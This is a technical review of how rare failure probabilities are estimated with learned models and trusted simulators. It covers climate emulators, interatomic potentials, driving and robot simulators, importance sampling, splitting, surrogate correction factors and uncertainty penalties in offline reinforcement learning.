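Even a model that forecasts extremes well several days ahead may give them the wrong long-run frequency. Let s be the state of the atmosphere a few days before a possible extreme, h(s) the probability that the extreme follows, and μ(s) the long-run probability density of s. The long-run probability of the extreme is then

p = ∫ h(s) μ(s) ds.

A forecast starts from an observed state, so a forecast test checks h(s) in states that the real atmosphere has produced. A model that runs freely for years must also produce those states at the right frequency. Suppose a pressure pattern occurs in one summer in ten and leads to record heat one time in 1,000. If the model produces the pattern half as often as it should, it also halves the probability of record heat arising this way, even if all its forecasts from real examples of the pattern are correct.

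The heat-wave emulator's forecasts over the last ten days were accurate enough to select promising PlaSim simulations, but its own five-week simulations gave the wrong return periods. Each selection used a fresh PlaSim state, so the emulator's errors had little time to accumulate.

The records in the forecasting studies were also much more common than the failures that usually require a rare-event sampler. In a stable climate, a given month has a one in 40 chance of breaking a local record from the previous 39 years, and the chance is higher in a warming climate. Good forecasts of such records are weak evidence of a model's accuracy on one-in-a-million events.

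Learned climate emulators can simulate enough years to estimate much rarer events, but the estimates depend on the shape of the emulator's tail. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* analysed 10,560 emulated years, in which daily rainfall went well above the ERA5 maxima. But the fitted rainfall tail had an upper limit at 56% of the locations, whereas earlier studies had generally found no such limit. The earlier studies may have included too much moderate rain in their fits, but the emulator's heaviest rain may also differ from real rain.

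The difference matters a great deal for rare events. The standard formula for the probability that rainfall exceeds a high threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds the threshold at all, is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. At y = 5σ, this probability is about 1 in 58 for ξ = 0.1 and 1 in 1,024 for ξ = −0.1. At y = 10σ, it is 1 in 1,024 for the first shape and zero for the second. If real rainfall had the first shape and the emulator the second, the emulator would never produce rain this heavy.

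## What have molecular, driving and robot simulators shown?

Chemists also use learned models to observe events too rare for the trusted simulator. Unlike weather researchers, they can check any single arrangement of atoms with a quantum calculation. Driving and robotics researchers have to compare simulators with each other or run physical trials.

### Learned interatomic potentials

A molecular dynamics simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats. The forces can come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation that is accurate but slow. A learned interatomic potential is a model, often a neural network, that predicts the energy and forces from the atoms' positions after training on such calculations. Its predictions take milliseconds instead of hours, according to *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated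 adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025).

Atoms spend most of their time vibrating around low-energy arrangements. To react, they must pass through higher-energy arrangements, which form a barrier. The reaction rate is roughly proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. An ordinary simulation may never cross a high barrier, so chemists raise the temperature or add an artificial force to push the atoms over it. The training data for a learned potential often come from ordinary simulations, so they contain few states near the top of the barrier.

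### Wrong rare events despite small test errors

The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, October 2026) reports that learned potentials for about 9% of 112 materials got rare events qualitatively wrong despite very small test errors. The figure comes from *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Kang, Purcell and colleagues, 2024).

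Kang and colleagues chose materials with DFT simulations of up to 60 picoseconds in a public repository. They trained potentials on random snapshots and tested them on others. For all 112 materials, the average error was below 1 meV per atom in energy and 0.01 eV/Å in force. They then ran simulations with the potentials at 300 K, collected states for which six versions of the model gave conflicting predictions, calculated those states with DFT and retrained. Ten materials needed several rounds of retraining, although their initial test errors were no worse than the others'.

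If forming a defect counts as failure, two of the ten show opposite errors, a missed failure in copper iodide and a false one in silver gallium selenide. In copper iodide, atoms occasionally leave their places and form a short-lived defect. This took more than 35 picoseconds in the DFT simulations, if it happened at all. Kang and colleagues deliberately trained on a simulation without a defect, and the resulting potential produced none in 30 runs of a nanosecond (1,000 picoseconds) each. In silver gallium selenide, after 480 picoseconds, the potential produced a defect that is not stable in DFT.

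Retraining on uncertain states corrected both potentials, while training on up to 300 random snapshots did not remove the false defect. But removing the defect increased the average test error for silver gallium selenide, because the model also had to fit a high-energy region with few training points. Choosing the version with the lower test error would therefore have kept the false defect.

The 9% may be too low, because retraining can correct only errors that appear in the simulations. Kang and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty for silver gallium selenide. With two of them, the simulations used to collect new data never formed the false defect, so the error remained. A potential with an even rarer error could pass the whole procedure.

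Kang and colleagues used ordinary molecular dynamics rather than a rare-event sampler, and their study does not show how far the learned potentials' probabilities were from the true ones. The DFT simulations were too short to measure how often copper iodide forms defects. To test whether the procedure could reproduce a frequency, they used another learned potential as the reference.

Learned potentials can be accurate when their training data include barrier crossings. Chepkasov and colleagues describe one for silver iodide that needed only 39 DFT calculations. Its energy barrier for moving silver ions was 0.107 eV, compared with 0.114 eV in DFT simulations. At 450 K, that difference changes the crossing rate by about 20%. But silver ions move easily in this material at that temperature, so even a short training simulation contains many crossings.

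### Steering into uncertain regions

Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, deliberately steered simulations toward states the model knew little about. They trained eight neural networks on different parts of the data and used the disagreement between their energy predictions as a measure of uncertainty. They then added a bias to the energy:

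E_bias = A[exp(−s²/B²) − 1],

where s is the disagreement, scaled for the number of networks and atoms, and A and B are constants chosen by the user. The bias is zero where the networks agree and approaches −A where they disagree strongly. Since atoms tend toward lower energy, the simulation drifts into uncertain regions. Chemists can then calculate some of the states it reaches with DFT and add them to the training data.

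One test used acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms. The table shows the number of jumps in half a nanosecond and the spread in the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond not involved in the jumps.

| Simulation | Proton jumps | Standard deviation of bond length |
|---|---|---|
| 350 K, no bias | 0 | 0.03 Å |
| 350 K, uncertainty bias | 90 | 0.03 Å |
| 620 K, no bias | 48 | 0.04 Å |

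The bias made the reaction common without shaking the rest of the molecule as much as heating did. This is useful for collecting training data, but the 90 jumps do not measure how often the reaction happens at 350 K. A rare-event sampler would weight the results to correct for the bias, which Kulichenko and colleagues did not do.

Even with such weights, the answer would describe the learned potential. Its training data did not include reactions that break bonds, and its barrier was 6.3 kcal/mol instead of the 4.7 from DFT. At 350 K, this error alone makes the reaction about ten times too slow. Scaling the 48 jumps at 620 K down to 350 K with the rate formula gives about one expected jump in half a nanosecond for the learned barrier, so it is unsurprising that the unbiased run had none. The same estimate for the DFT barrier is about nine jumps.

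Kulichenko and colleagues tested the full cycle of steering and retraining on glycine, a small amino acid. The biased simulations collected 289 training points in a high-energy region, compared with 105 for unbiased simulations at the same temperature. The resulting model was much more accurate along high-energy paths than the model trained without the bias. But as with silver gallium selenide, it did worse on an ordinary test set of mostly low-energy states, where its error was about 0.11 kcal/mol larger.

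*Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) found that a similar bias led simulations to both rare events and regions where the model was extrapolating. This is useful for collecting training data, but a biased run can mix real reactions with the model's errors, and DFT calculations are needed to tell them apart.

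The method relies on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong, but they can all make the same mistake. Cezar and colleagues found that the disagreement among 20 models of liquid water was considerably smaller than their actual errors. When the researchers searched for structures with a chosen level of error, the real errors were about twice the target. Rescaling the disagreement to match known errors largely fixed this for moderate targets, but worked less well above about 200 meV/Å, where there were fewer examples to calibrate on.

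Uncertainty-driven dynamics also struggles with slow motions, because the forces that govern them are weak. In *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Datasets*, Schäfer and Kästner (2026) point out that if a model underestimates a small force, even a well-calibrated uncertainty will be small, so a bias based on it hardly speeds up the motion. Their method steers toward unfamiliar arrangements of atoms, regardless of the model's uncertainty. In a viscous ionic liquid, it produced a mean squared displacement of particles up to twice the best result from uncertainty-driven dynamics.

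### Failures that occur in only one simulator

Searching for failures can also make them common in a driving simulator. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) found no collisions in 2,000 plain simulations of a commercial truck's planning software, while adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. But a collision in one simulator may be an artefact of that simulator.

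Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often failures recur in other simulators. They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. A search varied the shape of the road to try to make the car leave its lane. The ensemble version of the search ran every road in two simulators at once and favoured roads on which the car strayed far from the centre in both. The researchers then ran some of the failures five times each in the third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred every time.

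On average, 70% of the failures from the ensemble search were valid, compared with 65% for an existing method that searches two simulators separately and then combines the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator. More than half of the single-simulator failures therefore did not recur reliably in both of the other simulators. Part of the ensemble's advantage comes from an easier test, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to pass in only one more. Single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total.

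The share of the ensemble's failures that were valid depended heavily on the choice of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, it was 99% for one driving network but only 25% for another. With BeamNG and Udacity, it was 55% for the first network and 80% for the second.

Sorokin and colleagues did not test any failures on a real road. A failure in all three simulators could still come from a simplification they share. Two of them, Udacity and Donkey, use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. A failure in only one simulator could also be real if no other simulator models its cause. Keeping only the failures that the simulators agree on therefore removes some false failures but can also discard real ones. Cross-checking two weather models has the same limitation.

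Programmers wrote the physics and graphics of all three simulators by hand. The experiment shows that a search can return many failures specific to its simulator, but the 47% figure does not carry over to learned world models. Errors in hand-built simulators come from sources such as simplified tyres or unrealistic images, and they do not necessarily grow as events become rarer in a data set. Learned models add errors where their training data are sparse, and several models trained on the same recordings can have the same gaps.

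In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small physical car as well as a hand-built simulation of it. Differences between simulated and real sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it responded to commands. Inserting virtual obstacles into real camera images reproduced real failures better than fully simulated images did. This matters for learned video models because they generate the images and can introduce errors into the driving system's input.

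### Correcting a proxy with a few real tests

Instead of discarding failures that might be false, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a cheap proxy to choose tests on the expensive target system. They first run a few scenarios on the target and fit a surrogate that predicts how badly it will fail in others. For each new scenario, they take n similar scenarios with both a surrogate prediction and a proxy score, and k more with only a proxy score. The estimated severity of failure is

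mean prediction + β × (mean proxy score of the k − mean proxy score of the n).

The factor β depends on how closely the proxy scores and predictions vary together. Suppose the mean prediction is 0.6, the proxy scores average 0.5 for the n scenarios and 0.7 for the k others, and β is 0.5. The estimate rises to 0.7, because the n scenarios seem milder than usual for that neighbourhood. If the proxy scores are unrelated to the predictions, β is zero and the proxy doesn't change the estimate.

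The method then selects scenarios that have high estimated severity and differ from those already tested, runs them on the target and refits the surrogate. The adjustment with β makes the estimate less noisy, but Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not remove the surrogate's bias. Correcting that bias requires the new tests on the target.

With the same number of target tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, though the gain was smaller in some comparisons. In one task, the proxy was a hand-built simulation of a four-legged robot and the target was the robot itself. When each method was limited to 30 target tests, about 60% of the method's tests produced failures, compared with 50% for a competing method. About 20% of the method's tests produced the most severe failures, which the competing method never found. These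 figures come from only two repetitions.

The benefit also depended on the proxy. In a task that paired synthetic street images with real ones, the correlation between proxy scores and surrogate predictions was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 14% to 24%. In a driving task, the correlation in failure regions was only about 0.15, and the proxy added little.

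None of the proxies was a learned world model. A learned world model could replace them, but its scores may be least informative in rare failures, where the method relies on them most. The share of tests that fail does not estimate the failure probability, because the method chooses its tests to find failures.

### Learned robot models compared with real trials

In robotics, researchers compare learned simulators with physical trials. A video world model predicts the camera images that a robot's actions will produce, so researchers can test a policy on a task without moving the robot. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), the predicted success rates do not always match the real ones but are useful for ranking policies.

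In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted and real success rates of six policies correlated at 0.983, with 90 sessions per policy. The model received the first image and each policy's sequence of actions, so the policy could not react to mistakes in the later images. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across a varied set of policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts for each. For several policies, the predicted mix of failure types also broadly matched the real one.

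A high correlation, like a correct ranking, can occur despite a consistent error. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they really were, although each comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy. In *DreamTrue*, a line fitted to the over-optimistic baseline models' results predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails in the reference simulator. Further training brought this close to zero and reduced the average error in success rates from 13 to 7 percentage points. An error of 7 points may be acceptable when comparing policies that often fail, but it is 70,000 times as large as a failure probability of one in a million.

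Deciding whether a generated video shows a failure can add another error. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked an automatic judge on 48 real recordings, half of them failures. The judge misclassified six of the 24 failures as successes, so it would miss about a quarter of failures even if the world model were perfect. It classified all 24 successes correctly, but that sample only shows with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 12%. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million would require a false-alarm rate far below one in a million, or most of the apparent failures would be false alarms.

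No study from 2026 appears to have searched a learned driving or video world model for failures and then tested those failures in real trials. *WorldFailBench* and *PlayWorld* come closest. *WorldFailBench* compares the types of failure and the task stages at which they occur, and its reference runs include some on a real humanoid robot. But both studies run existing policies and record what goes wrong, which mainly tests common failures.

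## Can a learned model guide the search while a trusted simulator counts the failures?

An engineer who has both a fast learned model and a slow trusted simulator can use the learned model to choose which inputs to simulate and the simulator to determine which of them fail. If the importance weights are exact, errors in the learned model make the estimate of the failure probability noisier but do not bias it.

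### Why the estimate stays unbiased

Importance sampling weights each draw x by f(x)/q(x), which cancels the proposal q in the expected value. A learned model can therefore choose q without biasing the estimate, provided that the trusted simulator supplies I(x), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the weights use the true density f, and q is above zero wherever a real failure can occur. The proposal can change between rounds as long as each round's q depends only on earlier rounds. Each round's estimate then has expected value p, the true failure probability, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the average over rounds does too.

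In the earlier pocket model, the real failures are X above 5, and the model adds a pocket of false ones between −5 and −4.5. If the proposal is f restricted to the model's failures, every draw has weight 3.40 × 10⁻⁶, the model's failure probability, which takes little compute to calculate. About 92% of the draws land in the pocket, where the trusted simulator finds no failure. The other 8.4% are real failures, and multiplying that fraction by the weight gives the correct failure probability, 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

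The false failures waste runs but don't add to the estimate. With N runs of the trusted simulator, the squared relative error is about 10.9/N, so a 10% error takes about 1,090 runs, compared with 350 million for plain simulation.

### The same division of work in splitting

In splitting, the trusted simulator generates every run, and the learned model supplies only the score function. A simple version shows why this does not bias the estimate. Whenever a run reaches a new level, the algorithm replaces it with R copies, each with 1/R of its weight. Each copy continues with the trusted simulator's own random draws, so it has the same chance of failing as the original had at that point. The expected total weight of the failing runs is therefore the failure probability p, wherever the levels are set.

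*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that adaptive splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability with any score function that puts all failures above a fixed final level. A learned score could break this condition by rating a real failure as safe. But the trusted simulator detects failures, so the user can automatically give each one a score above the final level.

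The score function still affects the variance. According to *Analysis of the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting method* (2017), the best score is the committor, the probability that a run in the current state will fail. A learned model can estimate it by simulating ahead, much as the emulator did when it guided splitting for heat waves. In the simple systems of *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), the committor kept the variance close to its ideal value, but with some simpler scores the variance moved further from it as the event became rarer.

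An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose a poor score function leads the runs to the main route to failure in only one repetition out of ten. Nine estimates will be near zero and the tenth about ten times too high. *Analysis of the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting method* suggests comparing results from different score functions, since the estimates all have the same expected value. If the results disagree by more than their error bars, there were too few runs. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the scores come from models trained on the same data, because they may all miss the same route.

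### A surrogate with a correction factor

Dubourg and colleagues turned the principle into a complete method for importance sampling. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, also called kriging, which predicts a normal distribution for the safety margin at each input x. The distribution's mean is μ(x), and its standard deviation σ(x) is zero at the training points and larger where the surrogate has less information. Since the system fails when the margin is zero or negative, the surrogate's probability that x fails is

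π(x) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For example, if the predicted margin is a quarter of a standard deviation below zero, π is 0.6.

Averaging π over the inputs gives the augmented failure probability,

A = ∫ π(x) f(x) dx.

This is not yet an estimate of p, because it mixes the randomness in x with the surrogate's epistemic uncertainty. Dubourg and colleagues use it to build a proposal,

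h(x) = π(x) f(x)/A,

which is the ideal proposal with π in place of the unknown I. The weight f(x)/h(x) is A/π(x), so

p = ∫ I(x) [A/π(x)] h(x) dx = A × C, where C = ∫ [I(x)/π(x)] h(x) dx.

The correction factor C is the average of I(x)/π(x) over draws from h. It equals 1 if the surrogate classifies every input correctly and with certainty.

1. Draw many inputs from f and average π(x) to estimate A. This step uses only the surrogate.
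2. Draw inputs from h with a Markov chain, which moves through the inputs in small random steps. The chain needs only the product π(x)f(x), so it can run before A is known. Keep about one step in ten, to make the draws nearly independent.
3. Run the trusted simulator on these inputs and average I(x)/π(x) to estimate C.
4. Multiply the two estimates. When both relative errors are small, the squared relative error of the product is about the sum of their squares.

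To try this on the pocket model, suppose the surrogate gives π = 0.9 for X above 5, π = 0.5 in the false pocket and π = 0 elsewhere. Then

A = 0.9 × 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.5 × 3.11 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.81 × 10⁻⁶.

About 14.2% of the draws from h are above 5, and each contributes 1/0.9 to the average. The draws in the pocket contribute zero. The correction factor is therefore 0.142/0.9 = 0.158, and 1.81 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.158 gives the correct failure probability, 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Reaching a 10% error takes about 600 runs of the trusted simulator, fewer than the 1,090 needed earlier, because the surrogate gives the pocket a lower failure probability and so fewer draws land there.

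Dubourg and colleagues tested the method on a sum of independent random variables, where failure means the sum exceeds a threshold, and on a curved shell roof that can buckle. The roof has 93 random variables, which describe its shape, thickness and material.

| Problem | Augmented probability | Correction factor | Corrected estimate | Reference | Trusted runs, method | Trusted runs, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
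| Sum of 2 variables | 5.03 × 10⁻³ | 1 | 5.03 × 10⁻³ | 4.78 × 10⁻³ | 112 | 522,000 |
| Sum of 50 variables | 1.95 × 10⁻³ | 0.99 | 1.93 × 10⁻³ | 1.91 × 10⁻³ | 1,800 | 1,100,000 |
| Sum of 100 variables | 1.83 × 10⁻³ | 0.93 | 1.70 × 10⁻³ | 1.73 × 10⁻³ | 2,700 | 1,450,000 |
| Shell roof | 2.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.641 | 1.32 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ | about 10,000 | 20,000 |

The reference values for the sums come from plain simulation, and the one for the roof comes from subset simulation, a relative of splitting. For the roof, the augmented probability was more than 50% too high, and the correction removed most of that error. But the method still needed about half as many runs as subset simulation to reach a similar relative error of 12–14%, a much smaller saving than for the sums. A less accurate surrogate needs more runs to correct it.

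The two-variable row shows a weakness in the error bar. All 100 correction runs agreed with the surrogate, so the method reported a correction factor of exactly 1 with an estimated error of zero. If 3% of such draws were false failures, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time. The final estimate was 5% above the reference, although sampling error in the other quantities could also explain much of that gap.

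### Rerunning only the samples near the boundary

Li and Xiu showed that sampling even a very accurate surrogate can give the wrong probability, and proposed a hybrid method that also uses the trusted simulator. The method draws a large sample from f and uses the surrogate to predict each input's margin. If the predicted margin is within γ of zero, the method runs the simulator to determine whether the input fails. Otherwise, it uses the surrogate's prediction.

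The surrogate can misclassify an input outside this band only if its error there is larger than γ. If its root-mean-square error is r, the probability of such a large error is at most r²/γ². To keep the error in the failure probability below ε, it is therefore enough to choose

γ > r/√ε.

This guarantee requires many simulator runs when failures are rare. Suppose failure means X above 5 and the surrogate predicts the margin 5 − X with a root-mean-square error of only 0.001. Guaranteeing an error below 10% of p requires ε = 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ and a γ of about 5.9. The band then contains 82% of all samples, so the hybrid method needs almost as many simulator runs as plain simulation. If the error were known to be at most 0.001 at every input, a γ of 0.001 would be enough, and only about one sample in 350 million would need a rerun.

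*Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism that the band stays small only if the surrogate meets a strong accuracy requirement, such as a small maximum error. Its method trains additional local surrogates near the boundary instead of rerunning every sample there. This saves trusted runs, but a learned model then decides which samples fail.

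Users rarely know r, so Li and Xiu also proposed an iterative version that doesn't need γ. It reruns the samples in batches, starting with those whose predicted margins are closest to zero. In their tests, it stopped once a batch of 100 left the estimate unchanged.

This rule can stop too early. In the first example, the failure probability was about 0.0036. With a fifth-degree polynomial surrogate, the method stopped after 1,000 reruns with an error of 0.0025, or 70% of the true value. With an eleventh-degree polynomial, it needed only 300 reruns and matched plain simulation exactly. The method can also require many more reruns. With a straight-line surrogate, it reran 428,900 of the million samples and was still off by 0.0057, more than the failure probability itself.

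Both versions work only if the surrogate's mistakes are near its predicted boundary. Suppose the system also fails when X is below −5, but the surrogate still predicts a margin of 5 − X, which is 10 at X = −5. A band wide enough to include this point would contain nearly every sample, and the iterative version would almost certainly stop long before reaching it. Missing these failures would make the estimate half the true probability.

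Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Hierarchical Neural Hybrid Method for Failure Probability Estimation*, used neural networks as surrogates and estimated probabilities around 10⁻⁵ with a few thousand runs of the trusted simulator, where plain simulation takes more than a million. Their error bound assumes that missed failures become rapidly less common as the predicted margin grows, which they justify by its fit to their numerical results. This assumption rules out a separate failure region like the one below −5, so the bound does not cover that case.

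### Choosing where to train the surrogate

The correction needs fewer trusted runs when the surrogate is more accurate near real failures. Active refinement improves accuracy there by using the current surrogate to choose the next training points. Dubourg and colleagues draw about 10,000 inputs from h, group them into clusters and run the trusted simulator at the cluster centres. They then refit the surrogate and repeat. Clustering spreads the new points over all the regions where failure is plausible under the surrogate.

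Refinement of the surrogate stops when the estimated correction factor is of the order of 1. The estimate comes from removing one training point at a time and predicting it from the others. This test needs no extra trusted runs, but it can only check the surrogate where there are already training points.

Gao and Karniadakis designed their refinement for problems with many random variables, where Gaussian processes often perform poorly. They start with a neural network trained on 512 inputs from f. In each round, they draw 10,000 candidates from the current proposal and choose 70 to run in the trusted simulator. They favour candidates whose predicted margin is close to zero and that differ from the points already chosen. They measure this difference in a ten-number summary of the input that the network learns. They then retrain the network and use it to set the next proposal.

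Besides the example with four failure regions described earlier, they tested the method on three physical problems with 100 random variables each.

| Problem | Reference probability | Estimate with selected training points | Estimate with random training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion through a random material | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Heating by a random source | 5.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
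| Heat conduction in a random plate | 7.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.57 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ |

In all three problems, the estimates from randomly chosen points were too low. On the diffusion problem, Gao and Karniadakis also tried a standard Gaussian-process method that stops refining when every sample is at least two of the surrogate's standard deviations from the predicted boundary. The initial surrogate met this condition after 220 runs, so refinement stopped. But it had wrongly classified every sample as safe, which made the estimated failure probability zero.

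The paper reports about 220 trusted runs per estimate for the refined method, compared with about 4,200 for the same sampler without a surrogate. However, the lower figure spreads the 512 initial runs over 50 repetitions. A single estimate would take about 720 runs, so the method would reduce the number of trusted runs by a factor of about six, rather than nineteen.

Gao and Karniadakis also use the surrogate to count failures in the final estimate, so the estimate is biased, although it was accurate in these tests. Running the trusted simulator on draws from the final proposal would remove the bias. If the weighted results had a standard deviation of twice their mean, 400 further runs would give a relative standard error of 10%.

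Renganathan and Booth try to avoid separate training and counting runs by using each trusted run for both. Their estimate relies on the identity

I(x) = Î(x) + [I(x) − Î(x)],

where Î(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure and 0 otherwise. A large sample from the surrogate gives the average of the first term, and the weighted trusted runs give the average of the second, which corrects the surrogate's mistakes.

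The first test function has four separate failure regions, and the five starting points missed three of them. The search found all four within 45 evaluations. For failure probabilities of 0.002 and 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, the estimates settled near the true values after about 100 and 200 evaluations, respectively. An estimate based only on the weighted trusted runs was consistently too low.

Renganathan and Booth's argument that their combined estimate is unbiased assumes the surrogate was fixed before the correction runs were drawn, but those runs were also used to train it. A Gaussian process fitted without noise reproduces its training values exactly, so I(x) − Î(x) is zero at every training point and the correction disappears, leaving only the surrogate's estimate. Their results may therefore be accurate because the surrogate was accurate, not because the correction worked. Training the surrogate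 on earlier batches and correcting it with a new batch would avoid the problem but would require some extra runs.

### Failures the surrogate considers almost impossible

Even with separate runs and exact weights, a finite sample can miss a failure region. Suppose the system fails when X is above 5 or below −5, so p is 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. The surrogate gives π = 1 above 5, π = 0.0001 below −5, and zero elsewhere. About one draw in 10,000 from h then lands below −5.

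With 1,000 trusted runs, there is a 90% chance that none lands below −5. Every run then agrees with the surrogate, so the correction factor is exactly 1 and the estimate is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, with no visible sign of error. If one run lands below −5, it has weight 1/π = 10,000 in the average, which raises the correction factor to 11 and makes the estimate about 5.5 times too high. The method is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, but most users would see only an underestimate.

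If π were exactly zero below −5, no draw would ever land there, and the estimate would be too low even on average. The usual remedy is a defensive mixture, which takes a share η of the draws from the original distribution:

q(x) = (1 − η) h(x) + η f(x).

Every failure that f can produce can now appear, and no weight f(x)/q(x) can exceed 1/η. Substituting this limit into the variance formula gives a squared relative error of at most 1/(ηpN). With η = 0.1, the method needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain simulation. Renganathan and Booth's sampler always takes some draws from f, starting with a share of 30% and gradually lowering it.

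Mixing in draws from f prevents the worst outcomes but does little to find rare failures. With η = 0.1, about 100 of the 1,000 runs come from f, and the chance that any of them lands below −5 is about 3 in 100,000. When π is 0.0001, h visits that region about 350 times as often as f does. Replacing a tenth of the draws from h with draws from f therefore raises the chance of missing the region from 90% to 91%.

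Sampling from a wider distribution can make the search more effective. If a tenth of 1,000 draws come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, there is a 99% chance that at least one draw lands below −5. The few that do would give only a rough estimate of that region's probability, but they would show that the surrogate needs more training there.

Widening the sampling distribution works less well with many random variables. If x has 100 independent components and the wider distribution triples the standard deviation of each, a typical draw has a weight of about 10⁻¹²⁶. Such draws may reveal failures, but mostly ones too improbable to affect the estimate. Finding the failures that do affect it requires some knowledge of how the system could fail.

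### When there is no trusted simulator to run

The correction may take too much computing time. The pocket example needed about 600 trusted runs even with a helpful surrogate, which would take 20 months on a single machine at one day per run.

Physical tests can replace the trusted simulator in some cases, but they supply only I(x). An engineer can stage a dangerous manoeuvre on a test track and see whether the car avoids a collision. To weight the result, the engineer must know how often other drivers make that manoeuvre, which is usually estimated with a model fitted to data. Even with perfect tests, a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1 in that model, as in the first section, would more than triple the estimate.

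For an unprecedented catastrophe, there may be neither a reliable simulator nor an acceptable physical test. This is a problem for guardrails like Scientist AI, which would have to estimate the probability of harms that no one has observed. A learned model can generate scenarios in which the harm might happen, and experts can judge whether they are plausible. But without a trusted source for I(x) and f(x), no correction factor can make the model's estimate unbiased.

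Estimating how often a language model produces a rare harmful answer is easier in this respect, because the evaluator can run the model itself. The evaluator can also compute the exact probability of a whole answer by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. This makes it possible to sample from a modified version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one.

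Long answers make these weights very uneven. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if all N sampled answers were harmful, the squared relative error would be about 1.7/N for 100-token answers and 54/N for 400-token answers. This is sampling error, which more runs reduce. The estimate is also subject to model error if the prompts come from a fitted model of users, or if the harm depends on how a simulated world responds to the answer.

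## What do uncertainty penalties and support constraints do to the estimate?

Without a trusted simulator to count failures in, an engineer can try to keep the sampler out of states where the learned model is probably wrong. Reinforcement learning has two tools for this. An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of states where the model's own uncertainty estimate is high, and a support constraint keeps the search inside or near the region that the training data cover. Both can help an agent find good policies, but their effect on a failure probability depends on where they enter the calculation, and in some places they make the estimate less conservative.

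### Penalties and halting rules

Both tools are common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy in a learned model but subtract a penalty from the reward at each simulated step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action, u an estimate of the model's error and λ the strength of the penalty.

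The penalty comes from a bound on the return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the expected future return from any state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the model's next-state distribution is within a total variation distance u of the real one, the error at that step changes the expected return by at most γu/(1 − γ). With λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalty λu is at least as large as this change at every step, so the penalized return in the model is never higher than the policy's real return. For γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

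The proof requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error everywhere, and Yu and colleagues had no estimate for neural networks that guaranteed this. They trained several networks, each predicting a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and used the largest predicted standard deviation as u. They acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee and leave λ for the user to tune. The penalty is also supposed to cover epistemic uncertainty, but a predicted standard deviation mainly describes randomness in the system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes disagreement between the networks as the typical measure today, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a penalty on epistemic uncertainty to train policies for real robots.

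*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradual penalty with a hard rule. A detector labels a state-action pair as known only if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be below a tolerance. When a simulated run reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a state called HALT and receives a low reward at every later step. The return in this modified model can exceed the real return only by an amount that depends on the tolerance and on errors in the starting states. In practice, the detector is a threshold on the largest disagreement among four neural networks, which does not guarantee that the model's error is below the tolerance.

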